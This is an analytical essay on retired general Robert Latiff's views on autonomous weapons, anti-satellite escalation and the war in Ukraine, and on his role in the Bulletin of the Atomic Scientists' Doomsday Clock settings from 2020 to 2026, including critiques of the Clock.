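Reichberg asked Latiff whether countries should ban AI in weapons. Latiff replied that a ban would be "neither feasible nor advisable", because the weapons are useful in combat and have a role under proper command. Instead he wants strict requirements for research, testing and use, written into regulations and contracts. He also calls for public debate and for international talks like those on arms control. He thinks scientists should restrain themselves until they have worked out how to make the technology safe.

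Latiff mainly complains that the Pentagon publishes principles without firm requirements. Contractors do most of its research, and they can ignore anything that isn't in the contract. This is a good practical point from somebody who spent years buying technology for the Air Force. But he may understate the existing policy, since Reichberg points to a January 2023 Pentagon directive that mandates a stringent review of weapons with autonomous functions. Latiff also praises European rules as specific and enforceable. If he means the European Union's AI Act, the comparison fails, because the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

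No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the ordinary laws of war apply to them. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. More than 100 countries wanted such rules, and seven of them led a push for negotiations on a treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, attributes the failure to Russian objections. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists the United States and Israel among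 the opponents.

The conference settled for developing an agreement by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding. Some news outlets called this a collapse, while AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) was more hopeful. The pessimists have the better case, because the agreement will need the same consensus that blocked the stronger mandate.

Latiff was right that a ban was not feasible, at least for now. A treaty could also fail to cover the systems that worry him most. Reichberg complained that the Geneva talks had focused too narrowly on weapons that act alone and neglected software that advises people. Rules on autonomous weapons would not have covered the analyst's report about the Chinese ship.

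### How a fight over satellites could spread

Latiff discussed worsening security in space in his interview with Mecklin, which took place before Russia admitted its November 2021 anti-satellite test. According to Reichberg, Latiff also argues in *Future Peace* that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty needs updating to deal with newer weapons. The treaty bans putting nuclear weapons in orbit but not shooting down a satellite with an ordinary missile.

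When a missile destroys a satellite, the fragments can stay in orbit for years and endanger everyone's spacecraft. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* puts the number of pieces larger than a centimetre at more than 1.2 million. Under the right circumstances, any of them could do catastrophic damage, even to the systems that control nuclear weapons. A few tests account for an outsized share of the debris large enough to track. In CSIS's *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons*, a US official recalls that a Russian test forced astronauts and cosmonauts to take shelter. Russia denied that the debris was harmful. Bateman (2022), in *Anti-satellite weapons are creating space hazards*, notes that the United States, China and India had also created debris by destroying satellites since 2007.

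Debris could widen a war by hitting the satellite of a country that isn't involved. It could also disable a military satellite during a crisis. The satellite's owner may not know whether debris or an enemy was to blame, and may retaliate by mistake.

Many satellites serve soldiers and civilians at once, so an attack meant for an army can hurt people far from the war. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled modems on a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, also cut the remote connection to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. Later that year a Russian official warned that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets. Many of them belong to American companies, so a strike could draw the United States into the war. It can also be hard to tell who is using a satellite for what.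 An expert interviewed in New Humanist says this is especially difficult with China, whose policy is to fuse its military and civilian sectors.

The loss of missile-warning satellites would be the most dangerous. They detect the heat of a launch, often well before ground radar can detect the missile. A country that loses them has less time to decide how to respond, and it must also work out why they were attacked. The enemy might want to stop it from tracking conventional missiles, but might also be preparing a nuclear attack. A government that fears a nuclear attack may put its own nuclear forces on alert, and the other side may mistake this for preparation to strike.

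Something similar happened on the ground in 2024, when Ukraine attacked two of the radars that Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles. One of them, at Orsk, was too far from Ukraine to support Russian operations there, so the Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw no direct military benefit in attacking it. Whatever Ukraine intended, the attacks weakened Russia's warning system and raised the risk of escalation.

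Governments have done a little to reduce these dangers. In April 2022, three months after the Bulletin published Latiff's interview, the United States promised to stop testing missiles that destroy satellites and urged other countries to do the same (Lambakis 2022, *The U.S. ASAT Test Ban*). The promise should reduce debris in peacetime, but it covers only tests, not attacks on satellites in a war.

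### Latiff on Ukraine, and the war since

Latiff has no known Bulletin article on the war in Ukraine, so this account relies on his brief remarks in the *Existenz* essay. He writes that Russia seems willing to fight in every way, including terror strikes on civilians, and to use any weapon "up to and including nuclear, without regard to moral issues". He also suspects that Russia overestimated its own technology. He offers little evidence, although Russia's failure to take Kyiv in 2022 fits a government that had overrated its forces.

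His remark about nuclear weapons looks too sweeping. Russia has threatened to use them but has not done so, even after Ukraine, which has none, attacked part of its nuclear arsenal with cheap drones in June 2025. Ukrainian agents hid the short-range drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases, some as far away as the Chinese border, and launched them remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, cites Ukrainian assessments that the drones destroyed at least ten nuclear-capable bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. Russia used some of the aircraft for nuclear command and control.

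The raid supports Latiff's point in the excerpt about low cost and long reach, although here the defenders benefited. The war has also escalated through attacks much deeper inside Russia and new kinds of weapons on both sides. It has not grown from a conventional war into a nuclear one, which was the fear the Bulletin's board expressed in a March 2022 statement.

Latiff also expects an aggressor to eventually find the losses from a long war unacceptable, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Russia was still fighting more than four years after the invasion, despite its losses. But Latiff gave no deadline, and the Soviet Union stayed in Afghanistan for nine years, so he may yet be right. Meanwhile, a long war gives both sides more chances to make a mistake. After the radar attacks, the Carnegie Endowment warned against overlooking the danger just because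 the outcome was uneventful, and the same applies to the raid on the bombers.

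## Latiff's part in setting the Doomsday Clock

Every year the Science and Security Board judges how serious dangers like these are, including the ones that passed without disaster, and sets the time on the Doomsday Clock accordingly. Latiff has taken part in this decision since the January 2020 setting.

### How the board chooses a time

Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who co-founded and edited the Bulletin, set the Clock himself until his death in 1973, when a board of experts took over. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*, the board has had its present form since 2008, when the organisation divided its directors into a Governing Board, which oversees the organisation, and the Science and Security Board. The Science and Security Board sets the Clock, advises the editors, tracks man-made threats, speaks for the Bulletin in public, and looks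 for new contributors and board members.

In its January 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists seventeen members of the board. Sixteen of them, including Latiff, set the Clock. The other member, who chairs the Governing Board, takes no part. Latiff is the only retired general. The others include the physicist Daniel Holz, who chairs the board, the climate scientist Inez Fung, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, and Jill Hruby, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads. Scott Sagan is also a member, and Latiff admits he should have cited Sagan's work on nuclear accidents.

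The board meets twice a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Its members consult colleagues in their fields and the Board of Sponsors, a larger panel of eminent scientists and security experts. Starkey (2024) explains that the sponsors recruit one another. They included thirteen Nobel laureates in 2020 and eight in 2026. The sponsors lend the Clock prestige, but the yearly statements don't show whether their advice has ever changed a setting, or whether the board's own members disagreed.

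Members settle on the time together, without a published formula. They look at figures such as the number of nuclear weapons and the rate of sea-level rise, and they consider whether governments are keeping their agreements.

Latiff may not have written any of the text explaining the clock's 2020 setting. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), Rachel Bronson, then the organisation's president, names John Mecklin as the writer and says the statement presents ideas the board had discussed. The board had met in Chicago in November 2019, but the statement also covers the American killing of an Iranian general in early January, so Mecklin must have kept revising it until shortly before publication.

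### Latiff's membership and his 2020 speech

Latiff joined on 16 October 2019, weeks before the Chicago meeting. Robert Rosner, then the board's chair, said in the Bulletin's notice that the organisation had long worried about technology advancing faster than people's ability to control it. He expected Latiff and another new member, the biodefence specialist Asha George, to help it "separate fact from fiction".

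The Bulletin listed Latiff as a member of its Science and Security Board in the 2020 statement, on its website in April 2024, and in the statements of January 2025 and January 2026. He was therefore a member when the board chose the current time. *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin’s Science and Security Board* (2026), the Bulletin's June notice of the latest change to the board, mentions no departures, and there is no sign that he has left since.

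At the January 2020 announcement, Latiff spoke about information warfare and disinformation, AI weapons, highly manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons and the growing possibility of conflict in space. Goulding reported that he called them "a witch's brew of ingredients for global conflict". The phrase suggests that these threats are more dangerous together than any one of them is alone, which is plausible. For example, a convincing fake video could mislead a government during the few minutes it has to decide how to respond to a hypersonic missile. But Goulding's short report includes no explanation from Latiff of how the threats would combine.

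The speech covered much the same subjects as the 2020 statement's section on disruptive technologies, in which the board described a trend towards "complex, high-tech, highly automated, high-speed warfare". Since speaking for the Bulletin is one of a member's duties, Latiff was probably presenting the board's case as well as his own. He is not known to have spoken at any later announcement.

### From 100 seconds to 85

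Latiff has been a member for seven settings. The board moved the Clock in four of them, always towards midnight.

| January | Time left | Main reasons the board gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 seconds, down from 2 minutes | Leaders were dismantling the agreements that had kept nuclear and climate dangers in check, and disinformation made both worse |
| 2021 | 100 seconds | Governments had to cooperate more, heed science and counter disinformation |
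| 2022 | 100 seconds | Leaders had not renewed the cooperation needed to reduce the risks |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | The danger was still unprecedented and had not eased |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Existing dangers had grown, and leaders had failed to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | The great powers had become more aggressive and nationalistic, and international agreements were collapsing |

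The 2020 move needed the most defending because the board claimed that the world was in more danger than at the height of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands more nuclear weapons. The board admitted that this claim "demands serious explanation". It argued that the new technological threats were at least as bad as in the previous two years, while governments were abandoning the treaties and negotiations they had used to manage older threats. Latiff's comment before the event, that both technology and failures of leadership were to blame, summarizes this argument fairly.

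Russia invaded Ukraine a month after the 2022 setting. In March the board condemned the invasion and warned that a conventional war could turn into a nuclear one, but it left the Clock at 100 seconds until the following January. When it moved the Clock, it cited both the risk of nuclear war and the way the invasion was weakening the norms that countries rely on when they cooperate against other global dangers.

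By 2025 the board was emphasising mistakes, and in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025) it warned that the war in Ukraine could become nuclear at any moment through a rash decision, an accident or a miscalculation. It noted that Russia had lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons and that Ukraine had fired American-supplied missiles deep into Russia. This emphasis is closer to Latiff's work on inadvertent war than to his remark that Russia would use any weapon without regard to morality. The 2026 statement adds Russian drone flights into NATO countries and attacks on nuclear power plants. It refers to "potentially destabilizing military tactics" but does not mention the clearest example from 2025, Ukraine's drone raid on Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

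The board's concern about military AI has become more specific. In 2020 it noted that armed forces were already using AI in command systems, which hackers could manipulate, and it wanted humans to keep firm control of nuclear weapons. In 2025 it cited reports of AI helping to choose targets in Ukraine and Gaza, as well as Russian plans to put AI into nuclear command. It also noted that the United States intended to deploy thousands of autonomous weapons within two years.

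In 2026 the board argued that relying too heavily on systems nobody can see inside could be dangerous even if a human always makes the final decision. This warning is better than the one from 2020 because it also covers false information that reaches a human decision-maker, as in the case of the Chinese ship. The board asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command.

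### Where the statements match Latiff's writing

Several passages in the 2026 statement could have come from Latiff. The board regards AI in logistics as relatively harmless and AI in command systems as a problem, much as he did in his *Existenz* essay. It also describes Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, as "essentially round two" of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Latiff criticises in the excerpt.

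None of this proves that he influenced the board. Mitchell, who studies AI, had joined by 2026, and many physicists opposed Reagan's shield long before Latiff wrote about it. The 2020 statement is a clearer example of wording that likely came from someone else. The board named "cyber-enabled information warfare" as the force making the other dangers worse, and the Bulletin's *Annual Report 2019* shows that Herbert Lin, another member, had published an article with that phrase in its title the year before.

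The main themes of Latiff's excerpt, the arms industry's influence and awe of weapons, are also missing from the statements. In the 2020, 2025 and 2026 statements, the board blames political leaders, and the only lobbyists it criticizes are the AI industry's, who want weaker European rules. If Latiff had shaped these statements much, arms makers would probably appear in them.

The similarities most likely exist because the Bulletin chose somebody who already shared its worries. On the day he welcomed Latiff, Rosner described the fear of technology escaping control as an old one. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current president, repeats it in *‘The odds are not in our favour’*, a 2026 Guardian article, where she says that science is advancing too fast for people to understand it, "much less control it".

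### Objections to the Clock

A common complaint is that the Clock doesn't measure anything. Discover's *The Doomsday Clock in Fiction and Reality* calls the setting a judgement call, with no equation that other scientists could review. The Bulletin accepts this. It says the Clock is not a forecasting tool and compares itself to a doctor, who looks at test results, talks to the patient and then reaches a judgement.

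The comparison between the board and doctors is only half right. Doctors can trust their judgement because they have seen many patients with the same symptoms and know how many recovered. Nobody has seen a nuclear war between great powers, so the board can't check its diagnoses this way. Its members know a great deal about the separate dangers, and their opinion is worth having, but it can't be accurate to the second.

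The sizes of the moves also make little sense as measurements. The board moved the Clock 20 seconds in 2020 for decaying agreements and other slow trends, but only 10 seconds in 2023, after a nuclear power had started the largest war in Europe since 1945. If a second always stood for the same amount of danger, the board would have judged the slow trends twice as bad as the war, which is hard to believe. The Clock shows whether the board thinks things are getting worse, but not by how much.

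Even the direction of the Clock's movement is hard to interpret over long periods, because the board has changed which dangers it considers. The Clock covered only nuclear danger until 2007, according to Lifehacker's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018). It stood at two minutes to midnight both in 1953, after the first thermonuclear tests, and in 2018, when the board was also considering climate change and disinformation.

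Combining the dangers also hides information. A nuclear war could kill millions of people in a day, while climate change does its damage over decades. If the United States and Russia agreed to cut their arsenals in a year when carbon emissions rose sharply, the board might leave the Clock where it was, and anyone who saw only the time would miss both changes. The board argues that the dangers are connected, since disinformation and declining cooperation make all of them harder to deal with. That is a good reason to study them together, but it doesn't explain why they need a single number. The board's statements are much more useful than the time because they discuss each danger separately.

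Some critics think the board has the wrong priorities. In a 2026 interview with Holz, Shapira asked why the board doesn't rank AI escaping human control first, as the most urgent and irreversible threat. In January 2025 the board called it "highly speculative" that language models could threaten humanity's existence on their own, though it expected the dangers to grow with each generation of models. It did not repeat that phrase in 2026, but it still gave more space to the use of AI by armies and propagandists than to AI escaping human control. Nobody outside the board knows how much AI contributes to the time on the Clock, so the time can't settle this disagreement.

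The Clock is also slow to respond to events, and its yearly setting suits trends better than emergencies. It did not move during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 or in the weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, when many people most wanted to know how worried to be.

Another problem for the board is that the Clock has little room left to move toward midnight. Feltman suggested in *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* (2018) that the board might be taking small steps to avoid running out of room. In 2020 the board began giving the time in seconds, which the Bulletin said in *Doomsday Clock Changed* (2020) was meant to underscore the need for action. In 2025 the board moved the Clock by one second and argued that, so near to catastrophe, even this should count as a sign of extreme danger. On a real clock, that would turn the minute hand by a tenth of a degree. All the moves since Latiff joined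 would add up to three and a half degrees, which most people wouldn't notice unless a caption pointed it out.

Jerry Brown, the former governor of California and the Bulletin's executive chair, has answered those who call the Clock a gimmick by asking how else anyone could convey such a danger. He has a point about publicity, since the 2020 announcement led to nearly 7,000 news stories in a week. But the board complained in 2026 that the great powers had ignored its previous warning. The Bulletin's figures for news coverage don't show whether the Clock has ever changed a government's policy, which is much harder to establish.

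Others see the Clock as a scare tactic that serves a political agenda. Kennette Benedict, a former head of the organisation, answered this charge in a Q&A for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, saying that human survival is not a partisan cause. Even if she is right, some of the board's recommendations are bound to look partisan. In 2026 it asked Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy", and a reader could share all of the board's fears about nuclear weapons and still disagree with that request.

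The board is clearer about what would turn the Clock back. In 1991 the Bulletin set it to 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest it has ever been, after Washington and Moscow had begun deep cuts in their arsenals and taken most of their bombers and long-range missiles off high alert. In 2026 the board made a much smaller request, asking them to keep to the limits of New START, their last major treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which was about to expire, and to exchange data as a sign of good faith.
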